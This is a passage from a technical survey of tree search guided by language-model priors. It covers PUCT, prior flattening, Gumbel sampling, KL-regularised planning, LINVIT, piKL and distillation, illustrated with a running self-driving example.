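simulations, or 16 billion with these numbers. Even with priors of 0.1 at both steps, it takes about 15,600. If the first step already improves the returns, most later simulations follow it and the two waits merely add up, to about 5,400. Random continuations help here, because they sometimes include the second step by chance. But a language model that overlooks an option at one node is likely to overlook it at the next, where the prompt is almost the same.

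In a two-player game, the planner also uses the prior to choose the opponent's replies, so an error in the prior can make a bad move look good. Suppose an otherwise attractive move has a tactical refutation, a single reply that defeats it. If an overconfident prior gives that reply almost no probability, PUCT may not try it within its budget. The search then tests the move mainly against weak replies, which inflates the move's average value. A driving planner that uses a prior for other drivers' behaviour has the same weakness if that prior nearly rules out a sudden lane change.

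Li and colleagues found that trained networks missed tactical threats in Gomoku, where the first player to line up five stones wins. With such a network supplying priors and values, the search scored 0% against the weakest setting of a specialised program at every budget from 100 to 1,600 simulations. The search did improve on the network alone, scoring 99.9% against it at 1,600 simulations. When hand-written-style rules that detect open lines replaced the network's priors and value estimates, the search scored up to 3.6% against the specialised program. Because the rules replaced both, the comparison does not show which was at fault.

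### Visit counts as a compromise between value and prior

PUCT began as a hand-made formula. Grill and colleagues showed that it approximately solves a well-defined optimisation problem. Their argument starts from each action's share of the visits,

π̂(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (|A| + N)

where |A| is the number of actions and one extra visit per action avoids division by zero. They also define a regularisation strength

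λ = c·√N / (|A| + N)

With these definitions, the PUCT score becomes

Q(a) + λ·P(a)/π̂(a)

so an action gets a large bonus when its share of the visits is small compared with its prior. Now let π̄ be the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(P‖π)

The sum is the expected value of choosing an action according to π, and the KL term penalises distance from the prior. The solution is

π̄(a) = λ·P(a) / (α − Q(a))

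where α is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for Q(a) and inserting the result into the PUCT score gives

α + λ·P(a)·(1/π̂(a) − 1/π̄(a))

Since π̂ and π̄ both sum to one, at least one action must have no more than its target share of the visits. The bracket is zero or positive for such an action and negative for any action above its target. PUCT picks the action with the highest score, so it never picks one above its target, and the visit shares tend to move towards π̄. Grill and colleagues also show that PUCT picks the action for which a tiny increase in its visit count would raise the objective fastest.

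The snapshot from the driving problem, with c = 1, shows the effect. The last column keeps the values Q(a) fixed and changes only the number of simulations:

| Action | P(a) | Q(a) | Visit share, N = 16 | Target, N = 16 | Target, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep speed | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| faster | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| slower | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
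| left | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| right | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

After 16 simulations, "left" is furthest below its target, so PUCT selects it next. After 1,000, λ has fallen from 0.19 to 0.03, and the target for "slower" is 72% of the visits because it has the highest value. In PUCT, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N for large N, so the prior influences the search less and less. A designer who deliberately adds a KL penalty can instead keep λ constant.

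The result is limited at a finite budget. Grill and colleagues prove that every visit share is within (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N) of its target, but only if the target stays fixed. In a real search, each new return changes Q(a) and therefore the target. Even for a fixed target, the bound is 0.07 with five actions and 50 simulations, but 0.75 with 300 actions and 100 simulations, which barely constrains the visit shares.

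For an untried action, Q(a) is only the default value. In the two-action example with a default of zero, the target share of "slower" after 50 simulations is about 0.2%. The extra visit in the formula already gives it a share of 1.9%, which is above the target, so PUCT does not select it. As λ shrinks, the target depends more on Q(a), which for "slower" is still a guess. The theorem describes how the search divides its visits given its current values, but it does not guarantee that those values are right.

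Grill and colleagues also tried a planner that samples each action in the tree directly from π̄, so even an unlikely action always has some chance of being tried. In the same two-action example, "slower" would have about a one-in-eight chance of being sampled within 50 simulations, whereas PUCT would certainly not try it. They compared MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that plans with a learned world model, with a version that used π̄ for searching, acting and learning. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the π̄ version did much better with 5 simulations per move, and the two performed comparably from about 24.

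### Rosin's bound

PUCT descends from PUCB, a bandit rule with a stronger guarantee. Rosin (2009) introduced PUCB in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* for slot machines with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a predictor that gives each machine a positive weight before play begins. The weights sum to one, like an action prior. PUCB adds an uncertainty bonus to each machine's average payoff and subtracts a penalty inversely proportional to its weight.

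The regret is the expected payoff lost compared with always playing the best machine. If M* is the weight of the best machine, Rosin proved that the regret over n plays is at most

17·(1/M*)·√(n·ln n)

The bound depends on the predictor only through M*. Lowering M* from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the bound fifty times larger, and it grows without limit as M* approaches zero. This confirms, in a more general setting, that the damage from a wrong prior depends on how little probability it gives the best action.

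The bound becomes informative only after far more plays than practical budgets allow. Regret over n plays cannot exceed n, so the bound is informative only when it is below n, which takes about 10,700 plays for M* = 0.5 and about 50 million for M* = 0.01. Rosin notes that the constant 17 is loose. PUCB can also take very long to try a machine with a low weight. If the favourite always gives a reward of 0.5, PUCB first tries a machine with a weight of 0.01 after about 2.3 million plays.

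The guarantee also does not carry over to PUCT. Weichart (2025) points out in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that PUCT's bonus has a different form and that its inventors never presented a complete proof. Rosin also assumes that each machine's payoff distribution stays the same, but in a tree search, the returns from a node change as the search below it improves.

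### Flattening the prior

The simplest fix is to mix the prior with a uniform distribution, as was already done to smooth the votes. Rosin analysed a mixture of two thirds predictor and one third uniform, which worsens his bound by a factor of at most 1.5 and guarantees each of K actions a weight of at least 1/(3K). Suppose there are five driving actions, with a prior of 0.96 for "left" and 0.01 for each of the others. The mixture raises the prior for "slower" to 0.073, which cuts its wait from about 2,700 simulations to about 65. Bringing the wait within a budget of 50 would take a uniform share of about 40%. With 300 actions and a uniform share of one third, an action to which the predictor gives no weight gets a prior of only 0.0011, and its wait is about 200,000 simulations.

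Rosin also derived a way to flatten the prior without a mixing weight. If P(a) is exactly the probability that a is the best action, weights proportional to √P(a) minimise the expected regret bound. In the same example, they give "left" 0.71 and each of the others 0.072, almost the same as the one-third mixture. The calibration discussed earlier is useful here, though the method tolerates some error. If no action's true probability is more than five times its prior, the bound gets at most five times worse.

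AlphaZero instead adds random noise to the prior at the root:

P′(a) = (1 − ε)·P(a) + ε·η(a)

Here η is a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter determines whether the noise is spread out or concentrated on a few actions. Li and colleagues' most consistent program sets this parameter to 10 divided by the number of actions, but keeps it between 0.05 and 1. With five actions, the upper limit applies and the parameter is 1, which makes all sets of probabilities equally likely. If ε is 0.25, an action with a 1% prior then has about a one in five chance of being tried within 50 simulations. If a uniform distribution with the same weight replaced the noise, the action's prior would be 5.75% every time, and the planner would never try it within those 50 simulations.

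Adding noise to the prior works well in training, where a program plays millions of moves and will eventually try an action it had overlooked. A car that has to brake now gets only one draw of the noise, which may not lead the search to consider braking. The noise also affects only the root, so it cannot uncover an unlikely action deeper in the tree. Danihelka and colleagues add that the noise does not guarantee an improvement and can make an already optimal policy worse.

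### Gumbel sampling and sequential halving

Danihelka and colleagues give a three-action example in which search does worse than no search. The priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the true values are 0, 0 and 1, and the planner can run only two simulations. If it tries the two most probable actions, it never tries the third and earns 0. Sampling an action from the prior would earn 0.2 on average.

Their remedy is to sample m candidate actions from the prior without replacement. To do this, the planner draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution for each action and keeps the m actions with the highest g(a) + ln P(a). In the example, the third action is among the two candidates 49% of the time, which raises the average result from 0.2 to about 0.49.

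Sequential halving then divides the budget among the candidates. The search runs in rounds, tries every remaining candidate equally often in each round, and discards the worse half. The ranking uses

g(a) + ln P(a) + (50 + n_max)·Q(a)

where n_max is the visit count of the most visited action. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, there are four rounds of 50 simulations each.

For the car, a search with 48 simulations and all five actions as candidates would run three rounds of 16 simulations, so "slower" would get about three in the first round whatever its prior. The prior still affects the ranking. With priors of 0.96 for "left" and 0.01 for "slower", the logarithms differ by 4.6. Ignoring the random numbers, "slower" can overcome that difference if its Q is about 0.09 higher than that of "left".

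This division of the budget suits a search at the root better than PUCT does. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that PUCT was designed to limit cumulative regret, the total loss over all tries. But a simulated crash uses only computing time, and at the root only the quality of the final choice matters. Danihelka and colleagues prove that if the search evaluates actions correctly, the expected value of their method's final choice is at least that of an action drawn from the prior. That choice may still not be the best action, because with hundreds of actions and 16 candidates, an action with a 1% prior will often be left out.

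The Gumbel method works well with very small budgets. On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations on the full board, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded MuZero. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, Gumbel AlphaZero was rated below PUCT in all four groups of games. The new search programs ranked above Gumbel AlphaZero in 92.7% of cases and above PUCT in 62.2%, in 19 games not used to develop them. Each program had 50 milliseconds per move, and the main findings were the same with 1,000 simulations. PUCT may have done better partly because 1,000 simulations give it time to reach many unlikely actions. Danihelka and colleagues expect the Gumbel method to help most when there are few simulations relative to the number of actions.

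### Using the spread of the returns

PUCT looks only at the average return, which can hide an occasional crash. Weichart derived rules that send more simulations to actions with variable returns. One of them, PUCT-V, selects the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c₁·P(a)·s(a)·√N/(1 + n(a)) + c₂·P(a)·ln N/(1 + n(a))

where s(a) is the standard deviation of the returns that followed a. In Weichart's experiments, the variance-aware rules matched or outperformed their ordinary counterparts without extra computational cost.

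For driving, it makes sense to look more closely at a manoeuvre that sometimes ends badly. But the rule is better for examining known risks than for finding overlooked actions, because it needs returns before it can measure their spread. If the program sets s(a) to zero for an untried action, only the last term can lead the search to try it. With Weichart's c₂ = 3 and the earlier Δ of 0.5, an action with a 1% prior would first be tried after about 17 million simulations. Even for an action that has been tried, s(a) stays small if its risk is a crash that has not yet occurred in any simulation.

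### When a larger budget gave worse answers

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found a case where a larger search budget made results worse, although the calculations so far suggest that it reduces the harm from a wrong prior. They used AlphaZero-style search to guide Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Game24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each action was a line of reasoning. The model proposed several candidate lines, their normalised probabilities formed the prior, and a trained value network scored the partial solutions.

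ReSCALE, their alternative, uses Gumbel sampling and sequential halving at the root, with the same language model and value network. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Search budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero-style | Game24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 56.0 | 55.1 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| medium | 56.7 | 57.9 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| large | 53.6 | 58.4 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

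On GSM8K, AlphaZero-style search scored 3.1 points lower with the large budget (16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem) than with the medium one. With the large budget, it did no better than a much simpler method that scored 53.4% by generating 32 complete answers with 3,500 tokens and using the value network to pick the best. The 1.4-point drop on Game24 is less convincing because results at each of the two larger budgets varied by about a point between search settings.

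Ugadiarov and colleagues examined search trees that had led to wrong answers and found that PUCT had spent most of its visits on a few actions. The imbalance grew with the budget, and the program then chose the most visited action. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Replacing sequential halving with PUCT lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. Giving the candidates equal visits in each round therefore seems to matter more than selecting them randomly.

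A wrong prior alone doesn't explain the decline, because the prior's weight λ shrinks as the budget grows. Larger budgets made the trees wider and deeper, so there were more chances for the value network to overrate a bad line of reasoning. The search can keep visiting an overrated action just as it does an action whose prior is too high. But ReSCALE used the same value network and improved as the budget grew, so the selection rule must have caused much of the decline.

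In *ReSCALE*'s setting, as in many others, two candidate lines can express the same idea in different words, and the search counts visits to them separately. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that this increases regret in a simple bandit. If every inferior option appears in m equivalent versions, the long-run regret of a rule with separate counts approaches m times that of a rule with shared counts. They therefore trained a small addition to the language model to estimate how familiar each line of reasoning already was, and used this estimate instead of the visit count. With the trained models otherwise unchanged, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.79 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.71 points for Qwen3-4B.

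Zhang and colleagues studied UCT, which has no prior. In PUCT, rewordings would also split the prior of a good action. If an action with a total prior of 0.10 has five equally likely versions, each gets 0.02, and with Δ = 0.5 the wait for the first try rises from about 40 simulations to about 700. A planner can avoid this delay by merging equivalent suggestions before the search begins, provided it does not also merge different actions, such as "left" and "right".

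## Keeping a policy close to the language model with a KL penalty

PUCT weakens the prior on a fixed schedule, since its regularisation strength λ shrinks as simulations accumulate. A designer who wants to set the prior's influence directly can write it into the planner's objective instead. The planner then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π‖P)

The penalty grows as the policy moves away from P, which now serves as the anchor policy. Because λ converts divergence into value, it has to suit the scale of the rewards. A λ of 0.2 pulls the policy strongly toward P if returns lie between 0 and 1, but has little effect if they run into the hundreds.

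### How much evidence overturns the prior

This objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Add a multiplier μ to make the probabilities sum to one, differentiate with respect to each π(a), and set the result to zero:

Q(a) − λ·ln(π(a)/P(a)) − λ + μ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = P(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

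where Z collects the terms that are the same for every action. Each action keeps its prior probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its value. For two actions, Z cancels:

π(slower)/π(left) = P(slower)/P(left) · exp((Q(slower) − Q(left))/λ)

"Slower" therefore becomes the more probable action once

(Q(slower) − Q(left))/λ > ln(P(left)/P(slower))

Suppose the language model gives "left" a probability of 0.95 and "slower" 0.05, while the search estimates their values at 0.2 and 0.8. The prior odds are 19 to 1, and ln 19 is about 2.94. The value gap is 0.6, so the two actions are equally likely when the penalty weight λ is 0.6/2.94 ≈ 0.20. With a larger λ, the planner still gives "left" the higher probability, despite its much lower estimated value.

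The condition requires the estimated value of "slower" to exceed that of "left" by λ·ln(P(left)/P(slower)), which is 0.59 at λ = 0.2. When value estimates are noisy, this margin stops a few lucky simulations from overriding a correct prior, but it also favors a bad action if the prior is wrong. When returns lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.2, an action with a prior below about 0.7% can never overtake a single rival that has all the remaining probability, because the required margin exceeds the largest possible difference in value.

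The handicap also depends on how the designer smoothed the prior. In the earlier example with four votes for "left" and none for "slower", the handicap is infinite without smoothing. Mixing in 10% of a uniform prior gave odds of 37 to 1, which makes the handicap 0.72 at λ = 0.2. Adding one vote per action gave odds of 5 to 1, which makes it 0.32 at the same λ.

The penalties add up over several steps. If the best plan is to slow down twice and the language model gives "slower" a probability of 1% each time, the penalty is λ·ln 100, or about 4.6λ, per step. At λ = 0.1, the plan has to return about 0.92 more to score as well as a plan whose probability under the language model was close to 1.

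### Swapping the two policies in the penalty

The penalty could also be KL(P‖π), the form implicit in PUCT. Papers don't name the two directions consistently. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* calls KL(P‖π) "reversed", while *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) calls it "forward". Calling KL(π‖P) policy-first and KL(P‖π) anchor-first is clearer.

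The anchor-first solution is the one from the previous section, π(a) = λ·P(a)/(α − Q(a)). With two actions, the preference flips when both have a probability of one half. Then α equals Q(a) + 2λ·P(a) for each of them, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

Q(slower) − Q(left) = 2λ·(P(left) − P(slower))

With the same numbers, 0.6 = 1.8λ, so the flip comes at λ ≈ 0.33. The table gives the resulting probability of "slower":

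| λ | Policy-first, KL(π‖P) | Anchor-first, KL(P‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.9999 | 0.92 |

The anchor-first policy shifts away from the language model's top-ranked action sooner but less completely. At λ = 0.05 it still gives "left" a probability of 8%, compared with about 1 in 8,600 for the policy-first version. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under the anchor-first penalty, all the inferior actions together get a probability of at most λ·(1 − P(best))/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best action values. Their share thus falls in proportion to λ, while under a policy-first penalty it falls exponentially. An 8% chance of a dangerous lane change would be unacceptable in a car that draws its action at random from the policy every second,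 but it would not matter if the car always took the most probable action.

The difference is much larger for actions to which the anchor gives almost no probability. If P(slower) falls from 0.05 to 0.0001, with the values and λ = 0.2 unchanged, the policy-first solution gives "slower" 0.2% and the anchor-first solution gives it 67%. This follows from the asymmetry of the KL divergence shown earlier, because only the policy-first penalty grows without limit as P(slower) approaches zero. The anchor-first solution would give "slower" 67% even at P(slower) = 0.

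This seems to make the anchor-first penalty the safer choice against a language model's blind spots, provided that Q(slower) = 0.8 is known, as both formulas assume. If the planner chooses what to simulate according to the prior, it may never learn that value.

### Both directions tested in chess

Miłosz and colleagues compared the two penalties in training. They took an openly available network that picks chess moves without any search, trained it further by self-play for 2,000 steps, and penalised departures from the original network. That network had learned to imitate the visit counts of a tree search, so it usually spreads its probability over several reasonable moves. The solution columns give the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a network drawing its moves at random plays a puzzle's whole solution:

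| Network | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Whole solution, hard puzzles | Whole solution, mate in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 93.85 | 0.199 | 0.161 |
| self-play, no penalty | 94.06 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| policy-first penalty | 94.83 | 0.178 | 0.126 |
| anchor-first penalty | 94.87 | 0.236 | 0.169 |

Without a penalty, the network ended up playing one sequence of opening moves 99.9% of the time. Both penalties prevented this. The policy-first network gave higher probability to some hard solutions but almost none to others, which lowers the geometric mean. The anchor-first network left more of the hard solutions with a non-negligible probability. The two networks were too close in playing strength to tell apart, and each configuration was trained only once.

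The weight of the penalty mattered at least as much as its direction. The original network failed 6.15% of the puzzles, and self-play without a penalty reduced this to 5.94%. An anchor-first penalty with a weight of 0.01 reduced it to 5.13%, but with a weight of 1 the failure rate was 5.91%, almost the same as without a penalty.

Neither penalised version learned the right move at any of the 390 positions where the original network had played a wrong move and given the right one a probability below 5%. Where the right move had started above 30%, they learned it about 41% of the time. Self-play can only reward moves that the network tries, so the anchor-first penalty's tolerance of unlikely actions didn't help here. That tolerance helps only if something else, such as forced exploration at the root, supplies the missing value estimate.

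### An overconfident anchor

A policy-first penalty also causes trouble when the anchor is overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) isolates this effect with an anchor whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance. The experiment kept that average fixed and varied only how widely the anchor spread its probability around it. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL terms and the training gradients exploded, training became unstable and returns fell.

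Those anchors imitated expert demonstrations and were not language models, but the logarithm of a tiny probability causes the same problem in both. Since chat models are often overconfident, smoothing or flattening their probabilities matters even more for a policy-first anchor than for PUCT. A tiny prior delays an action's first try in PUCT, while under a constant penalty it holds the action back even after the search has measured its value correctly.

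### LINVIT: how much data a good anchor saves

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, worked out how much a language-model anchor can speed up learning. Their algorithm, LINVIT, learns a task with a fixed number of steps, H, by attempting it repeatedly. Before each attempt it does three things:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities from how often each action has led to each state, together with an uncertainty that shrinks as the data accumulate.
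2. It works backwards from the last step and computes an optimistic and a pessimistic value for every action. Both include a policy-first penalty for leaving the language model's policy.
3. It builds a policy for collecting data. With probability 1 − 1/H this policy follows the penalised solution for the optimistic values. Otherwise it takes the action whose optimistic and pessimistic values are furthest apart.

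The last rule ignores the language model, so LINVIT keeps investigating poorly understood actions whatever their prior.

Let D be the divergence KL(π*‖P) between the best possible policy π* and the language model's policy, added up over all H steps. After T attempts, the proof limits the loss compared with the best policy to

λ·D + c/(λ·T)

where c depends on the size of the task. The term λ·D is the cost of the penalty, since even perfect learning would leave the policy pulled towards the anchor. The other term is the remaining learning error. It shrinks with a larger λ because a strongly penalised policy reacts less to errors in the estimated values. To keep the total below a tolerance ε, Zhang and colleagues set λ = ε/(2D), and the required number of attempts is then proportional to D/ε². The theorem as printed omits the factor D from the number of attempts, but the steps of the proof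 supply it.

If the best policy takes one particular action in each situation, D is the sum of ln(1/P) over the actions it takes. For ten decisions among five driving actions, D is 6.9 for a language model that gives the right action a probability of 0.5 every time, and 46 for one that gives it 0.01. A uniform anchor gives every action 0.2, so its D is 16.1. By this bound, the first model needs less than half as many attempts as the uniform anchor, and the second needs almost three times as many. A language model is worth using as an anchor only if its typical probability for the right action is higher than a random guess would give. If it gives the right action zero probability at any step, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

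When D is large but finite, LINVIT can still come as close as desired to the best policy, but it needs a smaller λ and more data. Lowering the probability of the right action from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies the data requirement by less than seven, compared with a factor of fifty in Rosin's bound for bandits.

This is hard to apply for two reasons. First, choosing λ requires knowing D, which depends on the best policy, and that is what the algorithm is supposed to find. A designer who assumes D = 6.9 when it is really 46 is guaranteed only a loss of at most about 3.8ε, instead of ε. Second, D is a sum, so it can hide a single dangerous gap. A model that gives the right action probability 0.9 in nine routine decisions and 0.0001 in the one that calls for braking has D ≈ 10, which still counts as much better than the uniform anchor.

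The bound is far too loose to serve as a budget. The constant c contains the number of states times A⁴·H⁶, where A is the number of actions and H is the number of steps. For five actions and ten steps, A⁴·H⁶ alone is 625 million.

Zhang and colleagues simplified the algorithm considerably for their experiments. SLINVIT takes the language model's top few actions, looks a few steps ahead, and scores each sequence by its estimated value plus λ times the sum of the action probabilities. Because it uses probabilities instead of their logarithms, an unlikely action lowers a sequence's score by at most λ. But the search never considers actions outside the model's top few.

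SLINVIT with GPT-3 completed 97.0% of 134 text-based household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 92.5% for the best alternative, which writes notes on its failures and tries again. In one task, the robot had to clean a cloth, but the language model proposed taking a towel. A value function exposed the mistake by checking which of the task's conditions the robot had met. The language model had written this function as a short program, which a person had reviewed once. The other methods had no such function, so the comparison does not show how much the prior term contributed.

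### Treating the language model as a Bayesian prior

The product P(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ) resembles Bayes' theorem, with a prior multiplied by a likelihood. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as Bayesian inference. They infer which action the agent probably took, given that the episode succeeded, and assume that the probability of success is proportional to exp(return/α). The result is the policy-first solution with α in place of λ.

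The exponential is an assumption, however. If Q(a) were the probability that an action leads to success, Bayes' theorem would multiply the prior by Q(a) itself. In the running example that gives 0.05·0.8 for "slower" and 0.95·0.2 for "left", so "slower" gets only 17%. This is the share of successful episodes that begin with "slower", but a planner needs to know which action is best. The Bayesian reading explains the form of the formula, but the designer still has to choose α.

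In practice, Yan and colleagues draw k suggestions from the language model, usually five, and pick one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). A small trained network supplies the Q values. They prove that this procedure approaches the exact solution as k grows, but with few suggestions the two can differ greatly. An action with a 5% prior appears among five suggestions only 23% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the exact solution would choose "slower" 96% of the time, but the five-suggestion version chooses it only about 22% of the time, however accurate its Q values are.

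On ALFWorld tasks that involve putting an object somewhere, the number of suggestions had a large effect. The table gives success rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-1.5, with a value network trained on five suggestions per decision:

| Suggestions per decision | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| training tasks | 19 | 62 | 77 | 65 |
| new tasks | 4 | 38 | 42 | 42 |

With one suggestion there is no choice to make, so that column shows the language model alone. Going from five suggestions to ten made the right action more likely to be on the list. Yan and colleagues suspect that fifteen did worse on the training tasks because the value network had to judge actions that had not appeared in its training. If so, a narrow prior can also protect a planner from errors in its evaluator.

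The same value network worked with other language models. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen solved none of the training tasks on its own but solved 35% with five suggestions and the network's values, and a 32-billion-parameter version rose from 35% to 77%. Since the language model never changes, the program can also store its suggestions and reuse them. In a simulated kitchen, reusing them cut queries during training from 2,933 to 434 and training time from 31 to 14 minutes.

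The language model's suggestions most clearly reduced the data needed when the agent had to learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. In the kitchen, the task was to prepare and serve a salad. Conservative Q-learning, a standard method for such data, earned an average reward of 0.32 with about 12,000 recorded steps, which means it learned to chop the vegetables but not to serve the dish. When restricted to the language model's suggestions, it earned 1.01 with about 1,000 steps. With 24,000 steps, the unrestricted method earned 1.33 and the restricted one 1.31, so the suggestions did not improve the final policy.

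Yan and colleagues also trained a small language model with an explicit KL penalty towards the large one. It clearly outperformed the same model without the penalty, but was more sensitive to α than the version that reweights suggestions.

### Diplomacy, where resembling people is part of the goal

All of this work keeps the policy close to the anchor to get a higher return, but in games with human partners, closeness can be valuable in itself. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move simultaneously and compete for 34 supply centres, and they must cooperate to do well. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, a program that learned without human games. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it plays poorly with anyone other than copies of itself.

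Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore used an anchor that imitates people. They trained a network to predict human moves and gave each player in the search the policy-first objective, with this network as P. Their algorithm, piKL, lets all the players choose repeatedly and keeps track of how well each action would have done against the others' choices. After many rounds each player's policy approaches

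P(a)·exp(Q̄(a)/λ) / Z

where Q̄(a) is the average value of the action over all rounds so far. This is the solution derived above, with the difference that the values depend on what the other players do, and they too stay close to human play. The final policy's divergence from the human anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ, so doubling λ halves the limit.

Jacob and colleagues compared several values of λ in the version of the game without messages. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. At λ = 0.001, it beat unpenalised search by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. In a mixed pool of eight programs, it averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 31.3% for unpenalised search and 7.9% for pure imitation. Staying slightly closer to human play thus improved results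 as well as predictions, since a player has to anticipate what the others will do.

Jacob and colleagues found a similar pattern in chess. A network trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999 predicted such players' moves 53.2% of the time. Adding a 50-simulation tree search with a moderately strong prior raised this to 54.3%, but weakening the prior further lowered it to 52.4%. Some search improved the predictions because good players also look ahead. Jacob and colleagues used both directions of the KL penalty, anchor-first in chess and policy-first in Diplomacy, and did not find the exact form critical.

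Meta's Cicero applied piKL to the full game of Diplomacy in 2022, combining the search with a language model that negotiated with human players in writing. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied piKL to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Different values of λ represented partners of different skill, and the anchor remained the original human model so that training could not drift away from human conventions.

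### What closeness to a wrong anchor costs

When the anchor is only there to save data, any departure from the best action is a pure loss. In the running example, the best action is worth 0.8, while the policy-first solution earns an average of 0.25 at λ = 1, 0.51 at λ = 0.2 and 0.77 at λ = 0.1. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that, in tasks with right and wrong answers, even the optimal policy under a constant penalty in either direction gives correct answers less than 100% probability. More data cannot remove this loss, because it comes from the objective, not the estimates.

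The remedy is to let the anchor's influence fade as the value estimates improve. Besides shrinking λ, as PUCT does, a designer can move the anchor. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps each update close to the previous policy instead of the original one, which limits the damage from noisy feedback written by a language model. The penalty then limits how fast the policy can move away from the language model, but no longer how far. If the values stay the same, K such updates have the same effect as a single update with λ/K. At λ = 1, one update raises the probability of "slower" from 5% to only 9%, but the fifth takes it past 50%.

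If a planner's anchor represents human conventions, fading out the KL penalty would defeat its purpose. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local custom even if it finds a more efficient solution. But a language model is a poor substitute for a record of what drivers do, since people seldom write about ordinary driving. Keeping a large constant λ towards a language model could therefore make the car follow conventions that depend on the model's prompt and that other drivers can't predict.

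A designer can keep the two purposes apart by using two anchors. With a language-model prior P weighted by λ₁ and a model of human driving H weighted by λ₂, both in policy-first penalties, the solution is

π(a) ∝ P(a)^(λ₁/(λ₁+λ₂)) · H(a)^(λ₂/(λ₁+λ₂)) · exp(Q(a)/(λ₁+λ₂))

As the search gathers evidence, λ₁ can shrink to zero while λ₂ stays constant. The policy then becomes proportional to H(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ₂), which still accounts for what other drivers expect but no longer depends on the language model's prediction.

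## Updating the prior from what the search found

A fading penalty lets the planner move away from a wrong prior within one decision, but the next decision starts from the same prior, and the search has to correct it again. A planner that makes many similar decisions can instead train the prior on its own search results. AlphaZero does this with its network, and a designer who can change a language model's weights can do the same with that model. Researchers call this distillation because it compresses the results of many simulations into a network that produces its output in one step.

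### Two training targets

After each search, the program adjusts the network to reduce KL(π‖P), where π is the search policy and P is the prior. This moves the prior towards a fixed search policy, whereas the similar-looking policy-first penalty kept the prior fixed while the policy moved. Each training step raises an action's score in the network if π(a) is larger than P(a), and lowers it if π(a) is smaller.

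AlphaZero's target for the prior is each action's share of the visits, n(a)/N. The main alternative is a softmax of the value estimates, exp(Q(a)/λ)/Z, which many programs also multiply by the current prior. The two targets can differ greatly. In the earlier snapshot of the driving problem, "slower" had the best average return but only one of the 16 visits, so a visit-count target gives it 6%, while a softmax with λ = 0.1 and no prior factor gives it 54%. A good result raises an action's softmax target immediately, even if the result was lucky, while its visit share grows only after the search has returned to the action several times.

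Visit counts are also coarse when the search runs few simulations. Five simulations can only produce shares in steps of 20%. Grill and colleagues tested the effect of this in Ms. Pac-Man by replacing visit counts with their exact solution π̄ in one part of MuZero at a time. With 5 simulations per move, most of the improvement came from changing the training target, but with 50, that change made no noticeable difference. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of such programs, notes that visit counts are unusable as a target when the search samples very few actions. If a Gumbel search divides two simulations between two candidates, each gets half the visits, however different their returns.

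The order of the arguments in the KL divergence also matters. A target π based on visit counts gives untried actions zero probability, so KL(P‖π) would be infinite, while KL(π‖P) stays finite. Cui and colleagues can put the prior P first in C-TRAIL because their target is a softmax of search values, which is never exactly zero.

### A loop that confirms itself

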